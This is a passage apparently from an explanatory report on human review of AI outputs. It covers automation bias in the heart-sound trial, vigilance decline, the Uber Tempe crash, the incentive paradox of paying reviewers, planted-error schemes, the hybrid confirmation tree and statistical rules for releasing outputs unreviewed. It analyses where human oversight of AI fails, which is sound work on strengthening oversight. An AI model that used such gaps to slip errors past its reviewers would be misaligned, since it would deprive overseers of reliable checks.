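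Half of the participants had to judge each recording before they saw the suggestion, and could then revise their answer. The researchers expected this to protect them, and it didn't. In the last block this group got 52% right, compared with 65% for the participants who saw the suggestion first. The gap is less than twice its standard error, so it is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but the trial gives no sign that it helps. (Other studies have compared the two orders, and the next section discusses them.)

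The participants who judged first showed no significant decline over the four blocks in their accuracy before seeing the AI's suggestion. They could still hear murmurs, so in the later blocks they were giving up correct answers because the AI disagreed. Their confidence in their own judgement also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led participants to doubt themselves first. After the experiment, only 12.5% of all participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% said so when asked directly whether it had changed.

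A real AI would probably fail more gradually than the one in this experiment, which would make its decline harder to notice. A real doctor could also examine the patient and check other information, which should make individual errors easier to catch. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the wrong suggestions in the last block from the effect of the mismatched pictures.

### Catch rates in office work

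Careful readers miss many errors even without a machine's suggestion. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) gave 60 students a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. Students working alone found 63%, and when they then met in groups of three, the groups found 83%. If the members' misses had been independent, the groups would have found 95%. The meetings only pooled errors that members had already found alone. The students were also overconfident about their inspections, much like the people who supervised an AI programmer in an experiment cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*.

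Panko's students knew that the spreadsheet was a test and had one short document to read. A clerk who has been accepting AI figures for months has less reason to expect an error, so 63% may be too high an estimate for routine review of similar material.

### Watching an AI act

A reviewer who doubts an answer can reread the source before anything happens, but a person monitoring an AI as it acts has to notice a problem, understand it and step in before the action takes effect. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, explains why this is hard with AI agents, systems that use software tools to pursue a goal. An agent decides how to carry out its task, works fast and can act in many systems at once, so it may have altered data or deleted files by the time the person understands what it is doing.

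The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people are badly suited to monitoring automated systems. Designers automate whatever they can, often because they think the human operator is unreliable, and leave the rest to the operator, who also has to watch a system that nearly always works and take over when it fails. Mackworth had already shown that people are poor at this kind of watching. Taking over is hard too, because operators lose their skill when they no longer do the task by hand, and they need more skill than before because the system usually fails in unusual situations.

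An operator who takes over also has to know what the system has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators in process plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the state of the plant. Operators who take over in an emergency don't have time for that. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely require manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

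Later studies support parts of this argument. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* describes a task in which people watched moving dots and had to step in before one of them hit an object. When 16 dots needed action in each block of just under two minutes, people improved with practice until they missed about 17%. When only two did, people missed more as the session went on, reaching 76% in the final block. The 76% figure is rough because it is based on only two dots per person, but the opposite trends are clear.

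Some evidence also suggests that people lose skill after working with AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI in colonoscopy. Before the AI arrived, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, when they worked without the AI, they found them in 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the drop.

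### Monitors and remote helpers in driverless cars

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to react. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road, but had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked up only about a second before the car hit her.

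The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also criticised Uber for having no adequate way to deal with operators who become complacent. Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one, and had disabled the car maker's own emergency braking while its software was driving. The process therefore depended on one person paying attention for hours to a car that usually drove well. Uber could review video of its operators at work, but it rarely did.

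Driverless taxi companies now rely much less on constant watching. Tesla opened its service in Austin in 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car, and began offering some rides without one in January 2026. Waymo runs its taxis with nobody at the controls. When a car meets a situation it cannot resolve, such as an unusual road closure, it sends a question to a remote helper. The answer is advisory, and the car continues to drive itself. In February 2026, Waymo told a US senator that about 70 helpers were on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars.

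Waymo has more than 40 cars for each helper, so helpers can't watch every car, and the design doesn't require them to. The car refers a case to a helper, who gives it full attention because there is a question to answer. This avoids the vigilance problem, but a helper can't correct a mistake that the car hasn't detected. The software in Tempe had more than five seconds in which it could have requested help, but it didn't identify the situation as dangerous until the last 1.2 seconds.

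### Why vigilance costs more as AI improves

Bainbridge was mostly concerned with what people are able to do, while Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, ask what motivates them to do it. They argue that reviewers must be paid more to keep checking as the AI gets better, and call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose a clerk reviews an AI's figures. Checking a figure takes effort the clerk values at $1 and catches 80% of the AI's errors, while accepting it unread takes no effort. The company cannot see whether the clerk checks, so it pays a bonus for every figure that turns out to be right. Checking changes the result only if the AI was wrong. When the AI's error rate is 10%, checking raises the chance of a right figure by 8 percentage points, so the clerk gains from checking only if the bonus is more than $12.50. When the error rate is 1%,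 checking adds 0.8 points and the bonus has to exceed $125.

| AI error rate | Chance that a check turns a wrong figure into a right one | Smallest bonus per correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | $12.50 |
| 1% | 0.8% | $125 |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | $1,250 |

The company pays this bonus on nearly every figure, including all those the AI got right. It can easily spend more keeping the clerk alert than the remaining errors would cost.

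Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises linearly with accuracy, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. Random spot checks of the clerk's work don't solve the problem, because most of the sampled figures will be right whether or not the clerk read them. More complicated schemes, such as a bonus for an error-free batch, might slow the growth but cannot stop it. For a worker who is indifferent to risk, pay must still grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/p. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, the first minimum rises a hundredfold and the second threefold.

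The proof depends on the assumption that pay can't fall below zero. With a 99% accurate AI, a fine of a little over $125 for each wrong figure would also make checking worthwhile, and a clerk who checked everything would lose only about 25 cents per figure on average. Few employers can fine their staff this way, but dismissal or a malpractice suit may have a similar effect on a professional. The model also leaves out people who check carefully because they care about the work. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, says that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when the AI rarely fails.

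An experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua fits that prediction. According to an account quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), he had 181 professional recruiters evaluate 44 job applications, and those with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none.

Bastani and Cachon conclude that an organisation may have good reasons to delay adopting a better AI, to drop human review and accept occasional failures, or to choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. They also expect review to cost less when the AI is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. If the AI fails mostly on contracts with amendments, a clerk can check only those and will find errors often enough to keep looking.

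### Planted errors

Yin and colleagues' own solution is to plant errors. Suppose the company replaces 5% of the AI's figures with wrong ones and pays the clerk for each one found. A payment of $25 gives the clerk an average of $1 for checking a figure (5% × 80% × $25), which just covers the effort, so a larger payment makes checking worthwhile. The cost stays at about $1 per figure however good the AI gets, because the calculation doesn't depend on the AI's error rate. The clerk must not be able to recognise the planted errors without checking, so Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's output slightly or reusing its past mistakes that someone has since corrected. They calculated how a reviewer who responds only to pay would behave, but did not test the scheme on people.

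Airports already do something similar. Their X-ray machines sometimes add a fake weapon to the image of a traveller's bag and immediately notify the screener that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) investigated whether such tests also help people find real targets in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In one of their experiments, 32 students searched for two letters, each appearing in about 10% of the displays. When the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained one of the letters, detection in the ordinary displays rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms.

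The benefit was narrow, though. In another experiment with 160 students, some saw extra displays with only one of the two letters. They got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking suggested that they looked first at shapes resembling the planted letter, rather than searching more of each display. Clerks at a company that plants only swapped digits would probably get better at finding those and keep missing overlooked amendments. This is a strong argument for planting copies of the full range of the AI's real mistakes.

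Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets, including slowing their responses and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, but they also raised false alarms, which can cancel the gain when the AI is already accurate. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases was no better than having two people screen every image. In document work, the company also has to make sure it removes every planted error before the results go out.

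### Breaks, workload and training

Long-standing evidence supports giving monitors breaks. Klein and Feltmate report that in Mackworth's experiments a half-hour rest, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline in attention. Urging people to concentrate did nothing. In a later experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Rotating people between watching and other work should help for the same reason. It would help less with misses that happen because problems are rare, since the next person also expects to find nothing.

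Reviewers also need enough time for each item. In vigilance experiments, people detect fewer signals when events come faster, even if the share of events that are signals stays the same. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. An organisation that measures its reviewers' catch rate during a quiet pilot should therefore expect a lower rate when the queue is long, unless it limits the volume.

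General training about AI looks weak. The 44 physicians in Pakistan had all taken the course and still followed wrong suggestions, though without an untrained group we can't tell whether untrained physicians would have done worse. Practice on the task itself has better support. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which people practised over several hundred trials until detection became automatic, after which their performance stayed stable throughout the session. In several other studies, people who trained with frequent signals later did better than those who trained with rare ones, even when signals were rare in the test. Both results suggest that new reviewers should start on material with many errors.

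Higher rewards for rare finds can help too. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when all targets earned the same. But when reward and rarity had opposing effects, the effect of rarity was stronger.

Some failures are hard for any individual reviewer to see. Schlicker and colleagues point out that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to notice that an AI has got worse, because they can track its results over many patients. Counting how often reviewers overrule the AI is an easy first check, but the count is ambiguous. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that scores the risk of repeated domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation 95% of the time.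 That could mean that the officers were careful and the system was right 95% of the time, or that they approved almost everything without thinking. To tell which, someone has to compare a sample of both accepted and rejected recommendations with what the right decisions would have been.

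## Whether the human should see the AI's answer first

In the heart-sound trial, participants gained nothing from judging each recording before they saw the AI's suggestion. Under a stricter arrangement, they would never see the suggestion. Suppose the company asks which of its 1,000 contracts contain a penalty clause. It can show the clerk the AI's yes or no for each contract and let the clerk decide. Or the clerk and the AI can answer separately, and a second clerk can decide the cases where they disagree.

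### How well people do with AI advice

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the analysis is mostly a test of AI advice. It measures differences in performance with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

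The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Where people were, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Two tasks from the same study show the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

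MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* quotes Malone's hypothesis that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

Like any test of complementarity, this comparison is relative, so it does not show whether a process meets a fixed standard. People with AI would pass a 65% standard for hotel reviews and fail a 95% standard for birds. The comparison also uses whichever party turned out to be better, which a company can't know until it has measured both. If the law requires a person to decide, the comparison with people alone is more relevant, and the advice did improve on their results. Vaccaro and colleagues add that people may be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors, which an average can hide.

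The AI systems in these experiments are also old. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the analysis found no overall effect when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to repeat the analysis for generative AI and found the original pattern again. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without outliers). Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, though other features of those experiments may explain that. The update covers only peer-reviewed papers, so it also lags behind the newest models.

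### The hybrid confirmation tree

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared advice with an arrangement they call the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer, and the AI judges it separately.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without AI advice, and that answer stands.

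Suppose the clerks and the AI are each right about 90% of the contracts, and their errors are independent. The first round then looks like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First clerk right | 810 contracts: agree | 90 contracts: disagree |
| First clerk wrong | 90 contracts: disagree | 10 contracts: agree |

The second clerk judges 180 contracts and gets 18 wrong. The first clerk and the AI made the same mistake on another 10, so there are 28 errors in total, a final error rate of 2.8%. The clerks make 1,180 judgements in total. In general, if the clerks' accuracy is p and the AI's is a, the second clerk sees a share p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a of the items.

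The tree also fits the formula for the final error rate. Both clerks must be right to correct an AI error, so the catch rate is p², or 81%. Both must be wrong to overturn a correct answer, so the false override rate is (1 − p)², or 1%.

The second clerk will probably do worse than this, because contracts that cause disagreement tend to be harder. With 70% accuracy on those 180, the second clerk would get 54 wrong, and the final error rate would be 6.4%.

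Berger and colleagues tested the tree on ten existing datasets with 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths seen in colonoscopies, detecting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The researchers simulated the tree by pairing people who had made judgements without advice, in every possible combination, and compared its accuracy with that of people who had received advice. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. In four of the ten, the margin of error includes zero. The tree needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases.

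A company can also adjust which errors the tree makes. If the company most wants to avoid missing penalty clauses, it can set the AI to answer yes whenever there is any doubt. In the extreme case, the AI always answers yes, and a contract counts as free of penalty clauses only if both clerks say so.

### Why advice does worse

The two arrangements differ only in how they resolve disagreements. Across the ten datasets, the person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. Berger and colleagues' averages give the following picture for every 100 cases:

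| Who was right at first | Cases | Correct after AI advice | Correct after a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 21 | 7.1 (34%) | 14.9 (71%) |
| The person | 13 | 10.4 (80%) | 6.1 (47%) |
| Total | 34 | 17.5 | 21.0 |

People who received advice mostly kept their own answer. That protected them when the AI was wrong, but they also rejected about two thirds of the advice that would have corrected them. When the AI was correct, the second person, who did not know about the advice, sided with it twice as often as the people who received advice. The tree was worse at stopping the AI's errors, but the AI was right in 77% of all cases, so the gains outweighed the losses.

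Berger and colleagues explain this with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart, here right and wrong advice, from a general leaning towards one answer. People followed contradicting advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. These averages correspond to a discrimination score (d′) of about 0.4. A score of zero would mean that they could not tell the difference at all, while someone who followed 80% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice would score about 1.7. The averages also show a clear leaning against advice, so people were both poor at recognising good advice and used too little advice overall.

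If errors are independent, a second clerk who is right 90% of the time sides with the AI in 90% of the disagreements where the AI is right and 10% of those where it is wrong. For advice to do as well, the first clerk would have to judge the AI's answers about as accurately as the second clerk judges the contracts. This is hard when people are good at the task, but advice can do better than a second clerk when they are poor at it. In one dataset, people spotted fake hotel reviews only 51% of the time without help, while the AI was right 87% of the time. Berger and colleagues also tested 16 conditions in which the AI explained its answers. The tree did worse than advice in three of them, all from this dataset, where the second person's judgment was little better than chance.

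Answering before seeing the advice does not seem to remove the problem, because people then defend their answer against good advice as well as bad. In six of these ten datasets, the same people first judged the cases without AI and later judged them again with it. The tree still did better than their second judgements, by 1.1 to 5.8 points. In the other four, where people saw the advice from the start, its lead was 0.2 to 6.6 points. The tasks differ too much for a precise comparison between the two groups.

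Showing the AI's answer can also make people less willing to admit doubt. In an experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants declined to judge 35% of the time without AI advice, but only 1% of the time with it. Paying participants for accuracy raised the rate with advice to only 7%. A company that wants its clerks to flag doubtful contracts would therefore lose most of those flags if it showed the clerks the AI's answer first.

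### When the person and the AI share evidence

Berger and colleagues studied what people do when the AI contradicts them, but agreement can also mislead people if they and the AI have relied on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient based on independent evidence, it is 83%. But if both read the same spot on the same X-ray and always give the same answer, the second flag adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats the AI as an independent opinion will believe the chance is 83%, a mistake economists call correlation neglect.

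Amin and colleagues model a person who makes this mistake when estimating an unknown quantity. The person and the AI each hold some pieces of evidence, and the overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's pieces that the person already has. If background knowledge has strength b, the person's evidence h and the AI's evidence m, the average squared errors are:

- person alone: 1/(b + h)
- AI alone: 1/(b + m)
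- person with AI advice: 1/T + 2λm/T², where T = b + h + m

The last term is the penalty for overlap. If background knowledge is as strong as the person's own evidence (b = h = 1) and the overlap is below 75%, the AI alone does best when m exceeds (1 − 2λ + √((1 − 2λ)² + 16λ))/(4λ). Above 75%, it does best whenever its evidence is stronger than the person's. The table gives both thresholds as multiples of the person's evidence.

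| Overlap | Advice harms the person while the AI's evidence is below | The AI alone does best once its evidence exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | never harms | 2.6 times |
| 50% | never harms | 1.4 times |
| 60% | 0.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 80% | 1.2 times | 1.0 times |

At 80% overlap, the person alone does best while the AI is weaker, and the AI alone does best once it is stronger, so the person with AI advice is never the best option. Amin and colleagues expect the overlap to stay about the same as AI improves, as long as the AI keeps using the same sources. If so, a person who never learns to use the advice better will eventually do worse than the AI alone.

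The result reverses for a person who weighs the evidence correctly, counting shared evidence only once. Advice never harms that person's accuracy, and the AI alone never does better than the two together, however strong it becomes. At 50% overlap, the AI needs 1.4 times the person's evidence to match an advised person who double-counts. At that point, an advised person who weighed everything correctly would have an average squared error about 5% lower than either. In this model, the AI overtakes the advised person because the person misuses the advice, even though the person still has something to add. Amin and colleagues therefore suggest training AI to predict what people miss. They have not tested the model on data, and nobody yet has a standard way to measure overlap in a real job.

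The confirmation tree is also vulnerable to errors that arise because the clerk and the AI rely on the same evidence, since it accepts every agreement between them as final. If both overlook an amendment on page 60, the second clerk never sees the contract.

### When human input lowers accuracy

The tree, too, becomes less accurate than the AI alone once the AI is good enough. If errors are independent, the tree is more accurate only while the AI's odds of being right are below the square of a clerk's odds. A clerk who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, so the limit is 81 to 1, or an AI accuracy of 98.8%. For clerks who are right 80% of the time, the limit is 94.1%. With a 99% accurate AI and 90% accurate clerks, the tree leaves about 12 errors in 1,000 contracts, compared with 10 for the AI alone.

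Shared errors lower the limit further. An earlier paper by the same group, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), tested the tree on six datasets. In all six, the tree beat a majority vote of three people, by 2.3 to 10.4 points, but was less accurate than the AI alone, even on the rearrest data, where the AI was only slightly better than the people.

Other recent studies have similar findings. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) analysed seven clinical case studies in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* and described a "dominance trap", in which people correct a much stronger AI less often. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that, in a forecasting contest about new ventures, averaging in human judgements never improved on the best model.

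There is also evidence that a decline is not inevitable. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, combined independent judgements according to how confident each party was, so an unsure person has little influence but a confident one can outweigh a hesitant AI. *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone*, from the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior, reports that this method can be more accurate than either the person or the AI alone, even on tasks where the AI is already better. Science of Intelligence's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research in which combining several people's diagnoses with those of several AI models gave the best results. Human input therefore lowers accuracy when it carries more weight than it deserves,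 which becomes more likely as AI improves if the weight stays the same.

### What independence costs

The tree's automation rate is zero, because a person has to make the first judgement on every item. If a contract takes 6 minutes from scratch and checking the AI's answer takes 2, as in the earlier example, advice takes about 33 hours of clerks' time for 1,000 contracts. A tree that needs a second clerk for a third of the contracts takes about 133 hours, more than the 100 hours one clerk would need without AI. If the tree leaves 44 fewer errors than advice, which matches its average lead in the ten datasets, each avoided error takes about two and a quarter hours of extra work. That is worthwhile only if an error would cause more trouble than that later on. Ferrario and colleagues make a similar point about human-AI research in general, which often reports that a combination is more accurate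 without saying by how much or how much effort it takes.

The calculation looks much better where two people already judge every item, as in the independent double reading of mammograms. The AI replaces one of them, who is then needed only when the AI and the other person disagree. In Berger and colleagues' six datasets, the tree used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements than a majority vote of three people in which the third voted only to break ties.

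The company should have its best clerk be the second person, who breaks the ties. When the tie-breaker came from the strongest third of performers, people from the weakest third did 17 points better in the tree than with AI advice. When the tie-breaker also came from the weakest third, the tree did about one point worse than advice. The best clerk would see only the disputed contracts, so this need not take much of their time.

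Independent answers also make it easier to notice when an AI gets worse. If the AI's accuracy in the contract example falls from 90% to 70%, the share of disagreements rises from 18% to 34%, and the company can see this without knowing the right answers. When clerks see the AI's answer first, they may accept its new errors, and the share of disagreements may hardly change.

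## Releasing some outputs unreviewed and sending the rest to people

The confirmation tree has an automation rate of zero because a person judges every item. To save more work, a company has to release some of the AI's outputs without review, usually those with a confidence signal above a cut-off, and send the rest to people.

### What the cut-off does to errors

Suppose again that the AI gets 900 of 1,000 contract values right, and that the clerk catches 80% of errors and wrongly changes 1% of correct figures. The table assumes a fairly good confidence signal, which gives most of the AI's errors low scores.

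| Figures released | AI errors among them | Errors in the rest after the clerk's review | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 29 | 2.9% |
| 300 | 1 | 26 | 2.7% |
| 600 | 12 | 21 | 3.3% |
| 800 | 32 | 15 | 4.7% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 10% |

Releasing the 300 highest-scoring figures unchecked makes the database slightly more accurate than checking everything, because the clerk would have introduced about three errors into those figures while finding one. Beyond that, errors increase at a rising rate. Releasing the next 300 figures adds 6 errors, and releasing the 200 after those adds 14.

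In general, if the company releases a share r of the items and a share e of those is wrong,

final error rate = r·e + (1 − r)·q

where q is the error rate of the escalated items after review. The earlier formula gives q, but the AI accuracy in it must refer to the escalated items only. When the company releases 600 figures, the AI is right on just 78% of the other 400.

In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026), of the company Egen AI, measured this trade-off for a small language model that answered reading-comprehension questions. They trained a simple scorer to predict from the model's internal state whether each answer was right. The model got 81% of the questions right on the kind of material used to train the scorer, and 65% on six other datasets.

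| Required accuracy of released answers | Share released, familiar material | Share released, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.5% | 39.1% |
| 95% | 62.1% | 20.7% |
| 97% | 38.2% | 9.0% |

A limit on the error rate among released answers does not guarantee the same limit for the whole process. At the 95% requirement on familiar material, released errors are about 3% of all answers, and 43% of the escalated answers are wrong. If the contract clerk reviewed the escalated answers with the usual catch rate, the final error rate would be about 6.6%, compared with 4.6% if the clerk reviewed every answer.

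A confidence signal can also be accurate on average and still be useless for choosing which answers to release. If a model is right 81% of the time and reports 81% confidence for every answer, its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but no cut-off can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Rescaling can't fix this, because it corrects scores that are too high or too low overall without improving how they rank the answers. Alves and Vermeersch tested a ready-made scoring model that came close to this example. Its scores matched actual accuracy well, but it could release only 0.2% of the answers at the 95% requirement. The language model's own stated confidence took just eight different values across 10,705 answers and allowed no releases at any of the three accuracy requirements. A larger model's stated confidence might be a better guide to which of its answers are right.

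### From a reject option to learned deferral

Letting a machine decline to answer goes back at least to 1970, when C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) traces the development from Chow's work to neural networks that answer only some questions, and then to systems that learn when to hand a case to a person.

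Chow's rule compares the expected cost of an error with the cost of a rejection. If a wrong figure costs the company $50 and a check costs $2, the company should release a figure whenever the chance of an error is below 4%. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) explains that this rule is a special case in which whoever takes over is always right. The contract clerk sometimes makes mistakes, so the company should release more figures and check only those with an error chance above about 6.2%.

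People are also better at some cases than at others. Suppose the AI is right on 70% of contracts with handwritten amendments and the clerk on 65%, while on contracts in foreign currencies the AI is right on 85% and the clerk on 99%. A cut-off on the AI's confidence would send the handwritten ones to the clerk first, which would lower accuracy on them. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, instead train a system to decide, for each case, whether to answer or to hand over to a particular expert. It uses samples of that expert's decisions, so it could learn to send foreign-currency contracts to the clerk. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) states the principle that a system should defer when a case is ambiguous in a way that favours the expert.

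Learned deferral needs more data than a simple cut-off, because the company must know how the clerk performs on each type of case. The company may also need new data when the clerk leaves. Some of Mozannar and Sontag's tests, including the one on chest X-rays, used simulated experts.

### How to approve a release rule

A company that has chosen a confidence signal still needs evidence that the released outputs will stay within its error limit. Cho and Sun show how to get this evidence for workflows in which one AI proposes an answer and another scores it. Their release rules have two settings: the lowest score that counts as a pass, and the number of attempts the AI gets. (The next section discusses retries with an imperfect checker.) With three possible cut-offs and up to ten attempts, there are 30 rules to choose from. The method has five steps:

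1. Run the workflow on pilot tasks. Each task gets one of the three cut-offs at random, and the workflow stops at the first answer that passes or after ten attempts.
2. Have experts mark every passing answer as right or wrong. An answer that passes on the third attempt counts as evidence for every rule with the same cut-off and at least three attempts, since all of these rules would have released it.
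3. Test each rule with an exact binomial test. This test gives the probability of seeing so few errors if the rule's true error rate were exactly at the limit. If a rule would have released 200 answers, 3 of them wrong, and the limit is 5%, the probability is 0.9%.
4. Correct for the number of rules. A company that tested 30 rules and accepted a 10% risk on each could easily approve a bad one by luck. Cho and Sun divide a total risk of 10% among all the rules. Each ten-attempt rule starts with a share of 1.1% and each shorter rule with about 0.25%, and when one passes, the others divide up its share. A ten-attempt rule with 3 errors in 200 answers would therefore pass.
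5. Choose the approved rule that releases the most. If no rule passes, experts handle every task.

The chosen rule then has at least a 90% chance of keeping the true error rate of released answers within the limit, however bad the scores are. This holds as long as the tasks keep coming from the same source and nobody changes the AI.

Cho and Sun tried the method on 8,495 questions about financial reports, with a 5% limit. They set aside 1,000 questions to test the chosen rules and ran the procedure 30 times on the rest for each number of expert evaluations. On average, the workflow released answers to 2.50% of the questions with 1,000 evaluations and 24.17% with 5,000. In both cases, about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong.

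With 1,000 evaluations, the method approved no rule in 27 of the 30 repetitions. In the other three, it approved a rule that required a perfect score within ten attempts, which released 25% of the questions. With 5,000 evaluations, it approved that rule in 29 repetitions. The AI was the same throughout, and the extra evaluations only provided the evidence needed to justify using it.

Cho and Sun also tried simpler rules, which did worse. These released an answer after three or five high scores in a row, without any expert evaluations. With cut-offs of 0.90 and 0.95, they released answers to 77% to 87% of the questions, but between 5.7% and 8.2% of those answers were wrong. When the scores had to be perfect, they released answers to at most 1.3% of the questions.

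The number of evaluations needed depends heavily on how far the true error rate is below the limit. In a simulation with a 10% limit, 600 evaluations were usually enough to reach the automation target when the error rate was five points below the limit, but 16,300 were needed when it was one point below. A company may therefore be unable to justify using a good rule. For example, on 1,676 especially hard questions, the perfect-score rule had an error rate of about 1.5% in the pilot data, but 800 evaluations were not enough to approve it at the 5% limit.

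The experiment used benchmark answers and a corrected automatic grader in place of working experts. Nobody answered the escalated questions, so the final error rate is unknown. The method also requires considerable expert time upfront. If evaluating an answer takes an expert as long as handling a question, the time spent on 5,000 evaluations is recovered only after about 20,000 further questions.

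### How many clean checks are enough

A company with a single fixed rule can use a simpler calculation. If 5% of the released outputs are wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains no errors is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 59. So if the company checks 59 randomly chosen outputs and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is under 5%. For a limit of 1%, it needs to check 299 outputs. The sample has to be larger if the company wants to allow for an error or two.

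| Limit on the error rate | Checks needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The company must draw the sample at random from the outputs that the rule would release, and fix its size in advance. Suppose the company plans to check 59 outputs but extends the sample to 93 if it finds one error. If the true error rate is 5%, extending the sample raises the chance of wrongly approving the rule from 5% to about 7.5%.

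Choosing the cut-off and testing it on the same outputs causes a similar problem. One scorer that Alves and Vermeersch tested had a cut-off chosen to make released answers 97% accurate. On answers not used to choose the cut-off, accuracy was 94.2%, so the error rate was nearly twice the intended rate. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) therefore recommends choosing the cut-off on one set of documents and testing it on another. If no cut-off meets all the requirements, the system shouldn't release anything on its own, and the company must not relax the cut-off after seeing the test errors.

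### How much review a confidence signal saves

Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested four AI models on six kinds of document work from financial services, such as extracting the terms of a fund and reconciling account balances. Testing each model on each kind of work with three set-ups made 72 configurations. Of these, 57 passed a demonstration by getting everything right on one case in one run. Only 32 passed a stricter production test, which required 99% accuracy over all cases and repeated runs, identical answers each time, quotations that appeared in the source, and confidence scores that distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

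When the AI gave only its answers, reviewers couldn't tell which were doubtful and had to check all of them. When it also had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share needing review fell to 49%. Ahuja set each cut-off on half of the cases, aiming to leave no more than 1% of the answers wrong, and tested it on the other half. Having the AI also check its own work lowered the share to 44%, but took 2.3 times as long as giving answers alone.

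In the test half, errors exceeded the 1% limit in 3 of 20 configurations with citations and confidence, and in 4 of 20 with the extra self-check. The paper's abstract describes only the self-checking set-up as failing to hold the limit.

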